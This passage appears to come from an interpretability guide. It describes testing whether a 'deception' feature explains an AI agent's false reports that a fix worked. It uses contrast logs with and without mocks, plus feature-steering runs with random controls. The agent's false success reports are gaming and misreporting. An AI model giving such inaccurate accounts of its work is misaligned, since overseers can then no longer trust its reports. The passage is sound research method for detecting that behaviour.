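Suppose the new examples include both false reports and mocks. The investigator writes logs that fit the label and logs that nearly fit it, with 50 of each of four kinds, and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

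| Log | If the feature responds to deception | If it responds to stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| False report, no mock | Fires | Silent |
| Honest report, with a mock | Silent | Fires |
| False report, with a mock | Fires | Fires |
| Honest report, no mock | Silent | Silent |

Only the feature's activations in the first two rows distinguish the explanations. The third row is most like the failed run, so the run itself can't settle the question. If the feature fires in both of the first two rows, it may have two roles or respond to fake things in general. If it fires in neither, something else in the failed run activated it, and the investigator needs to go back to the logs. Another near miss would be an agent that reports a fix that doesn't work but that it has good reason to believe in. If the feature fires there too, it may respond to false statements whether or not the agent had evidence that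 they were false.

To test whether the feature affects the behaviour, the investigator returns to the point just before the agent's report and lets the agent continue 100 times with the feature unchanged, 100 times with it set to zero and 100 times with it strengthened. As a control, the investigator also makes changes of the same size to several random features. The agent might make a false report in 60 of the unchanged runs, for example.

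- If setting the feature to zero lowers this to 20 and the random changes leave it near 60, the feature probably contributes to the false reports.
- If the number stays near 60, the feature may register deception without causing it, or similar features may do the same job. The investigator could then suppress several of them together.
- If it rises to 80, the feature was probably holding the behaviour back.
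- If strengthening the feature lowers the number, the investigator should check whether the agent is refusing, as Claude Mythos Preview did, or has become incoherent.

A fall from 60 to 20 still wouldn't show that the label is right. A feature for stand-ins might have the same effect, because an agent that lost track of the mock could write a different report. "Deception" would be a reasonable part of the diagnosis if the feature also fired on false reports without mocks and didn't fire on honest reports with them.
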